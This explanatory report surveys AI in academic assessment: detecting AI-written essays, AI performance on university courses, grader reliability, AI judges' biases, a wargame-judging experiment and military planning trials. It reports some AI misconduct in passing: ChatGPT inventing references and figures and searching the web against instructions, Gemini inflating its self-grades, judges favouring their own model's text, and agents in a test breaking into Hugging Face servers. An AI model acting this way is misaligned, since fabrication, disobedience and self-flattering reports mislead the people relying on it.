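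Such a small advantage is almost useless when most scripts are genuine. A marker with those abilities who read every script in the Reading exams would have suspected about 36 of the 63 AI scripts (57%), but also about 408 of the 1,134 scripts by real students (36%). Only about 8% of those suspicions (36 of 444) would have been right. A sensible marker who knew this would not report them, because an accusation of cheating is serious for the student.

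### Admissions officers and AI essays

Admissions officers can give an essay a lower rating without accusing the applicant of using AI. In *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) tested whether they do this, using applications to a master's programme in public policy at an American university.

The researchers chose 100 essays that applicants had submitted in 2023 or 2024 in answer to the same prompt. GPTZero, a commercial AI-text detector, had classified 50 as written by people and 50 as written mainly by AI. The researchers matched each AI essay with a human one from an applicant with a similar background. Five admissions officers read the essays in random order and rated each on two six-point scales, one for quality and one for how likely it was that AI had written it. One officer read only 60 essays, so there were 460 pairs of ratings.

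The study measures detection with a figure called the AUC. If s is the officer's suspicion rating, then:

AUC = P(s for an AI essay > s for a human essay) + ½ P(the two ratings are equal)

The detection score is the chance that a randomly chosen AI essay looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen human one, with ties counting as half. The officers scored 0.70, where blind guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1. They did not all contribute equally, since one rated nearly every essay "moderately likely human".

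Officers gave lower quality ratings to essays they suspected were written by AI. After adjusting for the applicant's background and an automated measure of essay quality, ratings fell by about 0.11 points for each step up the suspicion scale. An essay judged "very likely AI" was therefore rated a little over half a point lower, out of six, than one judged "very likely human". After accounting for suspicion, whether AI had actually written the essay made no detectable difference (the estimate was −0.03, with a standard error of 0.10). Applicants who write every word themselves may therefore be marked down for sounding like AI, and AI users may avoid this if their essays sound human.

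Isley and colleagues then looked for a penalty in the programme's actual decisions in the 2023 and 2024 admissions cycles. An applicant's chance of admission was 7.7 percentage points lower for each AI-written essay. The difference shrank to 1.5 points per essay when they compared applicants with similar records, using about 400 facts such as grades and work experience. The typical AI user had submitted 2.32 such essays, for a total difference of about 3.5 points.

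When the researchers also adjusted for essay quality, the penalty grew to 2.6 points per essay, or about 6 points for the typical user. The AI essays were better on average, and better essays help an applicant, so their quality had offset part of the penalty before this adjustment.

These figures rest on GPTZero's labels. It flagged only 0.8% of those who applied before ChatGPT existed, so it probably mislabelled few human essays, but nobody knows how many AI essays it missed. The two groups may also have differed in ways that 400 facts don't capture. The programme had forbidden AI, so officers had a reason to mark down work they suspected, although the admissions office did not screen for AI use. By the 2025 cycle, 56% of applicants had submitted at least one essay that GPTZero attributed mainly to AI.

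### Why the same kind of writing wins and loses

An exam marker judges whether an essay is accurate and well organised, and a correct account of how memory works is correct whoever wrote it. But an admissions officer reads an essay to learn about the applicant, so even a well-written paragraph about why someone wants to work in government is poor evidence that they do if a machine composed it.

Applicants also compete for a limited number of places, whereas a university can give a first to every exam script that deserves one. Good grammar helps an applicant less when most of the others have it too. Isley and colleagues found that essays improved sharply after ChatGPT appeared, but mainly in grammar, style and clarity. Qualities such as voice and evidence of leadership improved more modestly.

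The value of such an improvement depends on the rubric. *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays* (Park and Han, 2026) examines one rubric with 16 criteria worth 100 points in total. Three students of Korean language and literature used it to mark six essays by Korean schoolchildren and 24 by four language models. The models' essays averaged 71.8 points and the schoolchildren's averaged 53.4. Correct spelling and a suitably formal tone accounted for 8.2 points of the 18.4-point gap, or 45%. Every marker gave every AI essay full marks for spelling.

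The pupils scored higher than the models on natural Korean phrasing and creative content, and tied with the best model on creative expression, but the markers agreed poorly about these qualities. Without the points for spelling and tone, the models would still have led by about ten points, so good spelling doesn't fully explain their lead. The sample is tiny, the models date from around 2024, and the markers had helped to design the rubric after seeing which earlier essays came from machines. Even so, the breakdown shows that a machine can get a higher total while pupils lead on some of the qualities that readers value.

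### What a composition course adds

Most of the studies above evaluated only finished texts. Students in first-year composition, the writing course that many American universities require, must also write drafts, revise them after a teacher's comments, cite real sources, and do some writing in class.

A model can write a rough draft even after the essay is finished, so drafts are weak evidence of how a student worked. Revision is harder to judge. If a teacher writes "unclear" beside a sentence, the student can paste the comment into a chatbot and get a clearer sentence. But a comment like "why should I believe this?" may call for new evidence or a different thesis. A fair test would show teachers both versions of an essay in random order, without saying who or what had revised it, and ask whether the revision answered the comment.

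GPT-4 was obviously weak at citing sources. The few answers that markers at Reading suspected of misconduct included some that cited obscure literature from outside the course or references that didn't seem to exist. The exam didn't require a reference list, so this weakness mattered less there. A composition teacher who asks for full references, perhaps with copies of the pages cited, can catch an invented one in minutes.

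Having to write in class is an obstacle for students who have been handing in AI's work, though AI could write the same essay in seconds if the teacher allowed it. Contractor and Reyes had their students write a second essay on the same topic a week later, without AI. Students who had access to AI for the first essay still wrote slightly better essays than those who hadn't, by 0.24 standard deviations. But the students who had simply let AI write the first essay had lost their advantage. They were only 9% of the AI users, probably about seven people, so that result needs repeating.

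### Whole courses

*The Lazy Student's Dream* (Puthumanaillam, Bretl and Ornik, 2025) is the fullest test of AI on a single course. The researchers tested ChatGPT on a third-year course in aerospace control systems at the University of Illinois. They imitated a student who does as little work as possible by pasting about 115 pieces of coursework into the free version and handing in its answers. Scores were highest when they also pasted in the relevant lecture notes.

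| Part of the course | Weight | ChatGPT (%) | Class average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homework | 20% | 90.4 | 91.4 |
| Exams | 50% | 89.7 | 84.8 |
| Projects | 30% | 64.3 | 81.0 |
| Whole course | 100% | 82.2 | 85.0 |

Both totals are a B. The weights are inferred from the published scores, since no other weights reproduce both totals. For ChatGPT:

0.2 × 90.38 + 0.5 × 89.72 + 0.3 × 64.34 = 82.24

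ChatGPT passed comfortably because half the marks came from exams, where it beat the class. If the course had consisted only of projects, it would have finished 17 points behind the class. The projects required students to write a program, analyse how the system behaved and explain their design in a long report. ChatGPT scored 65.8% for its reports and 58.5% for its code. The report probably made up about four-fifths of the project mark, which would mean that most of the lost marks were for writing. In its reports, ChatGPT described methods well but was weaker at criticising results and defending design choices.

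In *Generative AI performance in core undergraduate mathematics*, Walker, Kalaydzhieva and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4o on all eight first-year mathematics exams at a British university. They copied its answers out by hand to look like the students' scripts, and the markers graded them together. GPT-4o averaged 71.1 and the students 69.1, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Mathematics exams resemble the part of the Illinois course that ChatGPT did best on, and they don't require a long report.

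By 2026, AI could complete coursework without a student pasting in the questions. UCLA Faculty Association's *Straws in the Wind* (2026) quotes a report on Einstein, a program that connects to Canvas, the software many universities use to run their courses. Einstein is an *agent*, a program that carries out a series of steps on a computer without a person directing each one. A journalist who tried it on a free statistics course found that it finished eight modules and seven quizzes in under an hour with a perfect score, though it took one quiz 15 times. A score on quizzes that allow 15 attempts is a poor guide to how Einstein would do in a composition course. In 404 Media's *What's the Point of School When AI Can Do Your Homework?*, Matthew Kirschenbaum, an English professor at the University of Virginia, said he doubted anyone would be discussing Einstein in a year, but he called it "symptomatic"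 of what was coming.

### What graders still fault

AI invented references at Reading, and in Illinois ChatGPT made up a settling time of 2.3 seconds for a control system in one project report. Both faults arise because a language model produces text that fits the context, and a plausible invented number or citation fits as well as a true one. Newer systems can search the web and run calculations, which should make such inventions rarer. But a model can still cite a real article that doesn't support the claim, and a marker has to open the article to notice.

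Generic writing may be harder to fix. ChatGPT's reports in Illinois followed one pattern (an observation, some technical analysis, then recommendations) whatever the project required. This may depend partly on how people use the model. Contractor and Reyes found that essays from students with access to AI were no more alike than essays from students without it. But most of the students with access asked for explanations and did at least some of the writing themselves, so the result doesn't show that a model writing alone no longer follows a formula. The gaps in reasoning that the Zurich markers found are a more serious fault, and the newer of the two models still had them.

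A third fault is misjudging the reader. In Illinois, ChatGPT used advanced concepts in reports for a course that hadn't covered them. GPT-4o similarly relied on results that students usually learn in their third year when it took the British integration exam. It scored 53.8 on that exam, against 66.8 for the students. A university essay is written for a teacher who has spent weeks telling the class which ideas matter and what they may take for granted. The British researchers told GPT-4o to answer as a mathematics undergraduate but gave it no course materials. In Illinois, adding the lecture notes raised the report mark by only about one point, from 64.9% to 65.8%, so missing information was probably a small part of the problem there. Current models can take in a whole term's notes along with a teacher's earlier comments, and it would be fairly cheap to repeat the Illinois projects with one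 of them and have the usual graders mark the reports blind.

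## How is work with no single right answer graded?

An essay has no answer key, so its mark depends partly on who grades it and what method they use. The simplest method is *holistic marking*, in which the grader reads the whole piece and gives it one mark for overall quality. This is quick, and it lets the grader reward a good idea that nobody anticipated. But a student who gets 62 out of 100 can't tell why they lost the other 38 marks, and neither can anyone checking the grade.

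A rubric makes the reasons for a grade easier to see, because the grader marks each criterion separately and adds up the results. But a good essay may score badly if the rubric has no criterion for what it does well, such as showing convincingly that the question rests on a mistake.

In *pairwise comparison*, the grader reads two answers and decides only which is better. After many such decisions, a statistical model can place all the answers on one scale. The usual choice, the Bradley-Terry model, gives each answer a strength. If answer A has strength a and answer B has strength b, then:

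P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a − b)))

People often find it easier to choose the better of two essays than to give each a number. When graders compare answers this way, two equally strong answers each win half the time, and an answer that is one point stronger wins about 73% of the time. However, the method produces only a ranking, so the best of thirty bad essays comes first whether or not it deserves to pass.

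A panel of graders can use any of these methods. The graders usually work independently, and the organisers then take the mean or median of their marks. If four graders give an essay 55, 58, 60 and 90, the mean is about 66 but the median is 59, because the median is less affected by the one high mark.

An *AI judge*, a language model that grades the work of a person or another system, can also use all these methods. Its main attraction is speed. A model can mark thousands of long answers in hours, whereas experts would take months.

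### One short answer and a rubric

Gaggioli, Casaburi and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Reliability and Validity of Large Language Models for Automated Assessment*, print a rubric that teachers used for final projects on a master's course in psychology in Milan. Students had to propose a way of improving mental well-being that involved a new skill. The real projects ran to 2,500 words or more, but suppose a student handed in this:

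"Many first-year students are lonely. I propose a weekly workshop where they practise asking for help. They would start by asking a stranger for directions and finish by asking for something that matters to them. The university could run it in the autumn term."

The table shows how two graders might mark the answer. They choose the same rubric level for every criterion, but one always gives the lowest mark in that level and the other always gives the highest.

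| Criterion | Maximum | Level that fits | Strict grader | Generous grader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 10 | Mostly coherent, with small gaps (5–8) | 5 | 8 |
| Originality | 8 | Some new elements (4–6) | 4 | 6 |
| Feasibility | 6 | Feasible but short of detail (4) | 4 | 4 |
| Pertinence | 6 | Highly relevant, with a clear new skill (5–6) | 5 | 6 |
| Total | 30 | | 18 | 24 |

The answer loses marks for coherence because it gives no reason why asking for favours would make anyone less lonely, and for feasibility because it leaves out who would lead the sessions and what they would cost. The graders agree about all of this, but their totals are six marks apart, a large gap on a course where the middle half of the 67 real projects scored between 25 and 28.

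Real graders could easily differ by more. One who had seen several similar workshops might call the idea derivative and give it only 2 or 3 for originality. The weights matter too. With 10 marks for coherence and only 6 for feasibility, this rubric favours a tidy proposal that would be hard to carry out over a messy one that would work.

### How much do human graders disagree?

The classic study of disagreement between graders is *Factors in Judgments of Writing Ability* (Diederich, French and Carlton, 1961). In it, 53 readers, including English teachers, scientists, editors, lawyers and business executives, graded 300 papers by first-year college students. They had nine grades to choose from. Every paper received at least five different grades, and 94% received at least seven.

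Those figures exaggerate the disagreement, because with 53 readers, one unusual reader can add another grade to the list. The correlation between readers is more informative. It is 1 if two readers' grades rise and fall together perfectly and 0 if they are unrelated, and for the typical pair it was 0.31. Squaring this gives about 0.10, so one reader's grades explained about a tenth of the variation in another's. Diederich and colleagues attributed more than half of the variation in grades to chance or individual readers' preferences. They also found a substantial core of agreement about which papers were good, and five "schools of thought" that accounted for most of the systematic differences in standards.

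Adding readers helps if they share such a core. If every pair of readers correlates at r, the average grade from a panel of k readers has a reliability of:

R = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

Reliability here is the expected correlation between this panel's average score and that of another panel of the same size. If the scores of any two readers correlate at r = 0.31, a panel of two has a reliability of about 0.47, and reaching 0.80 takes nine readers per essay, which few universities can afford.

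Teachers trained in the same grading method can still give the same essay very different marks. In *Reliability of Grading High School Work in English*, Brimi (2011) gave one student essay to 90 teachers in an American school district, all of whom had spent at least two days learning the same method of assessing writing. The 73 who used a 100-point scale gave it marks from 50 to 96. Brimi had given it 83. He was repeating a 1912 experiment in which teachers' marks for one paper differed by as much as 35 or 40 points.

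This was only one essay, and a range depends on just the two most extreme graders. The teachers also wrote their own rubrics from the method they had learned, so they could weight the criteria differently. The essay argued that abortion should be illegal, and Brimi accepts that some teachers' views may have affected their marks.

Markers within a university subject agree better than the readers in 1961 did. Corsi and colleagues cite earlier British research in which first and second markers' marks for compulsory psychology courses correlated at between 0.47 and 0.93. In a study of exam answers where neither marker knew the other's mark, the range was 0.47 to 0.72. An AI marker whose marks correlate with a teacher's at 0.6 may therefore agree with that teacher about as well as a colleague would.

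### Agreement beyond chance

Two graders' marks can correlate perfectly even if the graders never agree, as when one gives every essay exactly ten marks fewer than the other. Counting how often they give the same result would reveal this difference, but the count can mislead when one result is much more common than the others.

Suppose two graders don't read the scripts at all, and each passes 90% of them at random. They both pass a given script with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and both fail it with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. They therefore agree 82% of the time, though their grades contain no information. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this. If pₒ is the observed rate of agreement and pₑ is the rate expected by chance, then:

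κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

For the two careless graders, κ = (0.82 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0. Graders who passed the same share of scripts as these two but agreed on 91% of them would score 0.5, because 91% is halfway between chance agreement (82%) and perfect agreement (100%).

Kappa can be low even when agreement looks excellent. If two graders mark the same 100 scripts and each fails three, with no script failed by both, they agree on 94 scripts. Kappa is still slightly below zero, because they never agree on a fail. Whether this matters depends on the purpose of the exam, but it matters a great deal to the six students whose result depended on which grader they got.

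Ordinary kappa also treats all disagreements alike, so a B instead of an A counts as much as an F instead of an A. *Quadratic weighted kappa* counts a disagreement by the square of its size: a gap of one grade costs 1 and a gap of three costs 9. It then compares the total cost with the cost expected by chance:

κ_w = 1 − (observed cost / cost expected by chance)

How reliable an AI grader appears can depend on how its agreement with a teacher is measured. *Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System* (AlGhamdi, 2026) describes a study by Flodén in which ChatGPT marked 463 answers by master's students three times each. About 70% of its marks were within 10% of the teacher's, but for letter grades the ordinary kappa was only 0.139 and the weighted kappa was 0.41. ChatGPT's marks were usually close to the teacher's but often led to a different letter grade. Its most common mistake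 was to accept answers to a related but different question.

### How to fool a grader

Programs have marked essays since the 1960s. According to Gaggioli and colleagues, early systems relied on measurable features such as the length of the essay, the variety of its vocabulary and the complexity of its sentences. A simple version predicts the mark with a formula like this:

mark = b + w₁ × length + w₂ × rare words + w₃ × sentence complexity

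The developers choose the weights (the w's) so that the formula's scores match the marks people gave a set of old essays. Pupils who write long essays with unusual words also tend to argue better, so the scores can be close to human graders' marks without measuring the argument. The agreement breaks down once somebody writes an essay specifically to score well on the formula.

In 2014 Les Perelman, a former director of writing at MIT, and a group of students set out to fool commercial essay-scoring programs. They built the BABEL generator, which turned a few keywords into grammatical nonsense full of long words, and the scoring programs gave its essays high marks. No teacher would have been fooled, so the programs' agreement with teachers on ordinary essays had been a poor guide to what the programs were measuring.

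A modern language model would probably notice that such an essay makes no sense, but AI judges have weaknesses too. *Thumb on the scale* (Epstein, 2026) summarises the research. In 2023, Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with human preferences between chatbot answers more than 80% of the time. They also identified biases in AI judges, which can favour an answer because of its position in the pair, because it is longer, or because the judge's own model wrote it. In 2024, Panickssery and colleagues found that models better at recognising their own writing preferred it more strongly.

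Order is the easiest bias to control. Experimenters can show each pair twice, in both orders, and count a win only if the same answer wins both times. To control for length, they can compare answers of similar length or adjust the scores statistically. Using a judge model from a different company should reduce the bias toward the judge's own style, but not any bias that all the models share. This research is two or three years old, so the size of these biases may have changed.

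More recent evidence suggests that AI markers still respond to the surface of a text. Corsi and colleagues measured 33 features of student assignments, mostly stylistic ones such as vocabulary and sentence structure. Human marks were reliably related to five of them, and the combined marks of three AI models were related to 20. Some of this difference is statistical, because averaging several markers reduces noise and makes any relationship easier to detect. At one of the three universities studied, most of the features were no more strongly related to the AI marks than to the human ones.

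### AI marking of university work

The study by Corsi and colleagues is the broadest recent test of AI marking at universities. In March 2026 they had GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash mark 761 psychology assignments from Cambridge, Manchester Metropolitan University and Nottingham. They used a fifth of the assignments to choose the best prompt for each model, then tested those prompts on the rest. The table shows the weighted kappa between each model's marks and the human marks.

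| University | Assignments tested | Claude | Gemini | GPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge | 106 | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.61 |
| Manchester Metropolitan | 364 | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| Nottingham | 138 | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.35 |

GPT was clearly the best of the three models at Cambridge and the worst at the other two universities, so a university that chose its model from the Cambridge results alone could easily choose badly. Only about 12% of the gap between Cambridge and Manchester arose because the two had different mixtures of strong and weak work. The models were less accurate at Manchester on work of the same standard. The assignments or the students' writing may explain this, or the human marks there may have been less consistent.

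The models' accuracy also depended on the prompt. The researchers tried 27 prompts, which varied in how much of the rubric they included, whether they gave the usual spread of marks, and whether they told the model to mark each criterion separately. Gemini's typical error ranged from 8.6 to 11.9 marks, while GPT's stayed between 8.8 and 9.5. Including the full rubric made Gemini less accurate and didn't help the other two models. No prompt was best for all three, and a prompt that suited a model at one university often did badly at another.

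All three models kept their marks too close to the middle. When human markers put two assignments ten marks apart, the models typically put them only 2.5 to 3 marks apart. They gave first-class work (70 or more) about 12 marks too few and work below 50 about 12 marks too many. Part of this would happen with any second marker, because an unusually high or low mark is sometimes partly luck. If a second human correlated with the first at 0.6 and used the same spread of marks, a ten-mark gap would shrink to six on average, still at least twice the gap the models typically gave. Telling the models to avoid the problem didn't make any of them more accurate.

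A panel of models might seem the natural remedy, but averaging works well only if the members make different mistakes. If each model's errors have the same variance and any two models' errors correlate at ρ, averaging n models leaves this share of the variance:

ρ + (1 − ρ) / n

Corsi and colleagues found correlations of 0.74 to 0.78 between the models' errors, after allowing for the human mark. At a correlation of 0.76, averaging three models leaves 84% of the error variance, so the typical error falls by only about 8%. It would fall by 42% if the errors were independent. In the study, the panel of models did no better than the best single model at each university, but with a panel the university didn't have to guess which model was best. The models agreed with one another most at Manchester, where they agreed least with the human markers.

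Gaggioli and colleagues found even weaker agreement when five older models marked the 67 Milan projects. Claude 3.5 gave an average of 29.1 out of 30 and never went below 28, whereas the teachers' marks averaged 26.3 and went as low as 19. DeepSeek's average, 26.8, was close to the teachers', but its marks for individual students were almost unrelated to theirs. Inconsistent marking among the teachers may explain part of the poor agreement, but nobody can check this because the course kept no record of who marked what.

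AlGhamdi reports a far better result. Claude Opus 4.6 marked 60 of his computer graphics exams, handwritten in a mixture of Arabic and English, in about 45 minutes. On the 20 papers he also marked himself, its totals correlated with his at 0.97 and differed by less than one mark out of 20 on average. The exam included multiple-choice and short-answer questions, though, and the model had a detailed marking scheme. It was least reliable on drawings, and it sometimes gave credit for keywords when the student showed little understanding. AlGhamdi was the only human grader, so the study shows that the model can imitate one teacher's marking on his own exam.

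### Epstein's experiment

Most research on AI judges compares models or prompts. Epstein instead tested how much freedom the judge should have, an idea he took from wargames. Early nineteenth-century wargames settled each move with tables and dice. By the 1870s many umpires had switched to their own judgment because applying the rules was too slow, and organisers have used both approaches ever since.

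His test used an exercise about a real incident in July 2026, when AI agents taking an OpenAI test broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Seven roles, including the lab, the investigators and a regulator, took actions from a fixed script over six turns. Each game had 42 actions, so the nine games produced 378.

A player who takes an action claims a probability of success, p per cent, and gives arguments for and against. The rulebook turns the claim into a difficulty:

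difficulty = round((100 − p) / 5) + 1

A claim of 60% gives a difficulty of 9, which a 20-sided die meets or exceeds 60% of the time. The rulebook then raises the roll for each argument in favour and lowers it for each argument against, up to a limit of three, and adjusts for the player's resources. In one example the die showed 10 and the bonus was 2, so the total of 12 beat the difficulty of 9 and the action succeeded. When Gemini 3.1 Pro set the difficulty itself, it chose 12 with no bonus, and the same roll of 10 failed.

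Epstein replayed every action with its original die roll under four methods: the rulebook alone, an AI judge adjusting the rulebook's ruling, a judge setting the difficulty freely, and a panel of four judges doing the same, with the median used. Because the rolls stayed the same, any difference in outcome came from the ruling. He also ran two judges again on the same actions to see how often each gave a different ruling.

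| Comparison | Judge adjusts the rulebook | Judge decides freely |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, run again | 2.9% of outcomes changed | 15.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, run again | 6.1% | 13.5% |
| Opus 5 replaced by Gemini | 7.7% | 17.5% |

On a second run, Opus changed about 11 of the 378 outcomes when it started from the rulebook and about 60 when it did not. Replacing Opus with Gemini changed slightly more outcomes, but much of that change came from the same instability. Two equally good judges with these error rates would disagree on about 4.4% of outcomes with the rulebook and 14.7% without it. The choice of model therefore added only about three percentage points of disagreement, and nine games are too few to be sure of that.

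An average can hide such changes. The panel reversed 40 of the rulebook's 378 outcomes, but the number of successes rose only from 271 to 279, so the panel must have turned 24 failures into successes and 16 successes into failures. If these were exam results, the pass rate would have risen from 72% to 74%, but 16 people who had passed would have failed. Epstein didn't run the panel twice, so some of the 40 changes may be noise.

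The judges' answers did little to show which rulings were unreliable. The panel's rulings were about as likely to differ from the rulebook when its members' judgments were close together as when they were far apart. Every judge could answer "not sure", but none did in 1,511 rulings.

Epstein also checked whether the exercise's published conclusions held under different judging methods. One conclusion, that a new rule for releasing AI agents would be adopted, depended on 190 rulings. It held in all nine games under every method, and only one repeat run changed it, in one game. Another, that the next generation of agents would resume their predecessors' work, depended on 15 rulings. It held in six games under the rulebook and in all nine under the panel, and the number of games changed every time he reran a judge.

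The judges were less consistent than the models in the university study, where the same model gave nearly the same mark each time. The settings probably explain part of the difference. Corsi and colleagues set the *temperature*, which controls how much randomness goes into a model's output, to zero, while Epstein left it at the companies' default. AlGhamdi cites research by Xue and colleagues in which an older Claude model's agreement with itself, on a scale like kappa, fell from 0.985 at temperature 0 to 0.750 at temperature 1. Even at temperature zero, the least stable model in the university study changed the degree class of 13% of the assignments it marked repeatedly, because a shift of a mark or two can change the class of a borderline script.

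Epstein's paper is a preprint that no independent expert has reviewed, and his consultancy, which runs such exercises, could profit from wider use of these methods. The repeat runs came six weeks after the originals, so the companies may have changed the models in between. The main limit is that the experiment measures stability and not correctness, so a useless judge that passed every action would count as perfectly stable. Some improvement from the rulebook was also predictable, since a judge that starts from a fixed number has less room to vary. Epstein has not yet tested whether a rubric has the same effect when an AI judge marks essays or research reports.

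### What a benchmark should report

Epstein proposes that anyone who publishes AI-judged results should include a short statement about the grading. It would include the rubric, how far the judge could depart from it, and exactly which judge was used, with its settings and the software around it. It would also say how often a second judge disagreed with the first, and how often the first judge gave a different grade when it graded the same work again. To get that last figure, developers have to run the grading twice, which usually takes few resources compared with building the benchmark.

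They should also state how much of the score depends on judgment. If a program can check 85% of the marks and a judge awards the other 15%, a terrible judge can move the total by at most 15 points out of 100, though that can still change the order of two systems with close scores. Epstein also wants developers to count the graded items behind each conclusion, because a conclusion based on 15 rulings needs far more caution than one based on 190.

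The studies of university marking suggest some additions. At least two people should grade a sample of the same work blind, because we can't tell whether an AI judge's disagreement with one of them is serious without knowing how much they disagree with each other. The benchmark should report a chance-corrected measure of agreement, such as kappa, alongside the average score, and show separately how the judge grades the best and worst work. It could also include traps, such as a long, fluent answer to the wrong question. These steps can show that the grades are dependable, but dependable grades may still not measure the ability the benchmark is supposed to test.

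Epstein's own paper doesn't meet everything on his list. He didn't record the exact model versions or their temperature, and no human checked the rulings. He plans to have two wargamers rule on 40 of the actions without seeing the AI judges' rulings. This would provide the first evidence about whether any of the four methods produces correct rulings.

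## Can AI plan a military campaign from written sources?

AI systems have done well at short military plans and at answering questions about strategy, but there is very little evidence about whether they can plan whole campaigns. In US Air Force trials in 2025, the best software made fewer errors than military personnel when planning single missions. In early 2026, four commercial systems passed the US Army War College's oral exam for senior officers. Neither the trials nor the exam required a campaign plan.

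### What a campaign plan adds

A *course of action* is one candidate plan for reaching a stated objective with given forces. Suppose a commander wants a bridge put out of use by nightfall. The staff might offer several courses of action, each using different aircraft or a different route. The bridge, the deadline and the set of available aircraft are the same for all of them.

A *campaign plan* links a series of operations over weeks or months to a strategic aim. Planners deciding whether to destroy a bridge, for example, have to consider that their own army may need to cross it in three weeks.

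Some of what military planners need is in doctrine, the armed forces' published guidance on how to fight, and a language model has probably been trained on much of it. But planners can't get the aim of a particular war from doctrine. A government that wants a neighbour to leave one province needs a different plan from one that wants to topple the neighbour's regime, even if the forces are the same. Doctrine also doesn't specify how to divide limited fuel and ammunition between operations, or which operation has to finish before another can start.

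Planning a campaign is also difficult because the enemy can respond, for example by rebuilding a bridge or no longer using a road. An experienced officer can check a course of action fairly quickly against the aircraft's range and the time available. A campaign plan is much harder to assess, since its faults may appear only after the enemy has responded to it.

### The second Air Force trial

The Air Force ran three trials in 2025 called Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). In DASH-2, six companies and one military team watched crews match weapons to targets and then spent two weeks building tools to help them. According to the U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy*, the tools answered in under ten seconds and were about as accurate as people. Two companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions to roughly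 20 problems in an hour.

Major General Robert Claude, a member of the team behind the trials, was more cautious. He told reporters that the software produced ten plans in about eight seconds, while people produced three in 16 minutes, which makes the software about 400 times as fast per plan. But Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) quotes him as saying that the machine's plans "weren't necessarily completely viable". The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* reports that the errors were subtle and gives his example of a plan that relied on an infrared sensor without allowing for cloud.

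Both accounts could be accurate. A tool that is as accurate as people can still produce many bad plans if people do too, and the official account gives no figure for human accuracy. According to that account, though, one change to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70% to more than 90%. If a tool offered 300 solutions to each problem and 70% were valid, somebody would have to find the 90 or so that were wrong. Checking the plans could then take up much of the time saved in making them.

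### The best machine and the typical person

DASH-3, in September 2025, covered a wider range of problems, from planning an airstrike to protecting a disabled Navy vessel adrift. Henley reports in the Air Force's own account, *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, that 97% of the best tool's plans were viable and tactically valid, compared with 48% of the plans people made. The tools took less than a minute, while people took about 19 minutes.

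These figures compare the best of several machines with typical people, which favours the machines. If seven tools each had a true success rate of 80% and the Air Force checked 30 plans from each, the highest score would, by luck, average about 90%. The best of seven human teams would also beat the human average. Henley doesn't give the number of plans behind the percentages or the other tools' scores, so outsiders can't correct for this advantage. Luck alone is unlikely to explain a 49-point gap, but the conditions of the trial may explain a good part of it.

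Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the programme, described those conditions in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*. He had deliberately taken the participants outside their normal training. Most knew air operations, but the problems also involved ships and electronic warfare. One junior participant had only two years' training. Everyone received about 20 pages of background, including tables showing how well different missiles and jammers worked, and had an hour to solve the problems under pressure. People often forgot or misremembered the details. The company with the best tool had reworked every spreadsheet and converted the written parts of the briefing so that its software could use them.

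The simulation couldn't fully include weather, so the organisers also had to add it by hand, for example by announcing that an airfield had closed. The 97% is therefore weak evidence that the tools could now handle cloud, which had caused them trouble in DASH-2.

### What kind of software was it?

The Air Force did not name the companies, and its account describes what the tools produced but includes little about how they worked. Ohlund mentioned the risk that tools using language models will invent facts, which suggests that some of these tools used language models.

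But software can match weapons to targets without reading any prose, as a delivery firm's program matches vans to parcels. It scores possible pairings from a table and keeps the best. The 300 solutions per problem in DASH-2 look more like the output of such a search than writing. The Air Force's planning framework also suits this approach. Breaking Defense says the framework divides an operation into separate items, such as a unit or an event, and then proposes actions for each.

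If the best tool in DASH-3 worked this way, people did most of the reading when they converted the briefing, and the machine did the calculation. The result would still be useful to an air force, but it wouldn't show that AI can plan from written sources. Producing courses of action is also only one of the framework's 13 steps towards a workable plan, and Ohlund said none of the tools was ready for operational use.

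### The War College exam

The War College's exam is a better test of language, since students have to understand and answer spoken questions. Officers on its ten-month course take the exam after finishing their core classes. They know the 12 possible starting questions in advance, and the examiners choose three. For each one, the student makes a few notes, talks for five minutes and then answers follow-up questions for ten minutes. The examiners grade how well the student uses ideas from the courses, thinks strategically and communicates. To pass, a student needs at least a B in all three.

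In *Can AI Pass the US Army War College?*, Boyce, Nagl and Wheaton (2026) describe a test they call MilBench, in which eight examiners in three panels gave this exam to four commercial systems in February and March 2026. The examiners spoke with the systems through their voice modes. All four systems received the same instructions but no course materials. One question asked for a US strategy to keep hostile powers out of the Western Hemisphere, and another asked for a critique of a current US campaign.

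The table gives the results on the War College's scale, where a B is 3.00, an A is 4.00 and an A-plus is 4.33. Each mark is for one of the three categories.

| System | Marks | Mean | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | 3.98 | 3.33 | 4.33 |
| ChatGPT 5.2 | 15 | 3.38 | 2.67 | 3.67 |
| Grok 4.2 | 13 | 3.38 | 3.00 | 3.67 |
| Gemini 3.1 | 13 | 3.28 | 3.00 | 3.67 |

All four passed because their combined grades never fell below a B. However, ChatGPT's lowest mark was 2.67, a B-minus, and a student whose final grade in any category was a B-minus would fail.

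ChatGPT's first answers lasted about 30 seconds, even when the examiners asked for five minutes, and one panel noticed that it kept returning to deterrence. ChatGPT also described an outdated Pentagon procurement process as current, searched the internet after being told not to, and cited course material it had never seen. Gemini mixed up the names of two military concepts and gave itself two As and an A-minus for work that the examiners marked B, B and B-plus. Grok began confidently, but its tone annoyed the examiners.

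Claude usually set out a framework before answering, and with one panel it spoke for nine or ten minutes at a time. One examiner gave it an A-plus in every category. Another would rather have had a candidate who took a position and defended it than one with encyclopaedic knowledge.

Two of the core courses are on military strategy and campaigning, so the exam covers the subject, but candidates only have to discuss campaigns. No system had to produce a plan, with forces, dates and supplies, that an officer could carry out or criticize. Boyce and colleagues conclude that the exam measures understanding of strategic frameworks, and say that their study does not address whether AI can make independent, high-stakes decisions.

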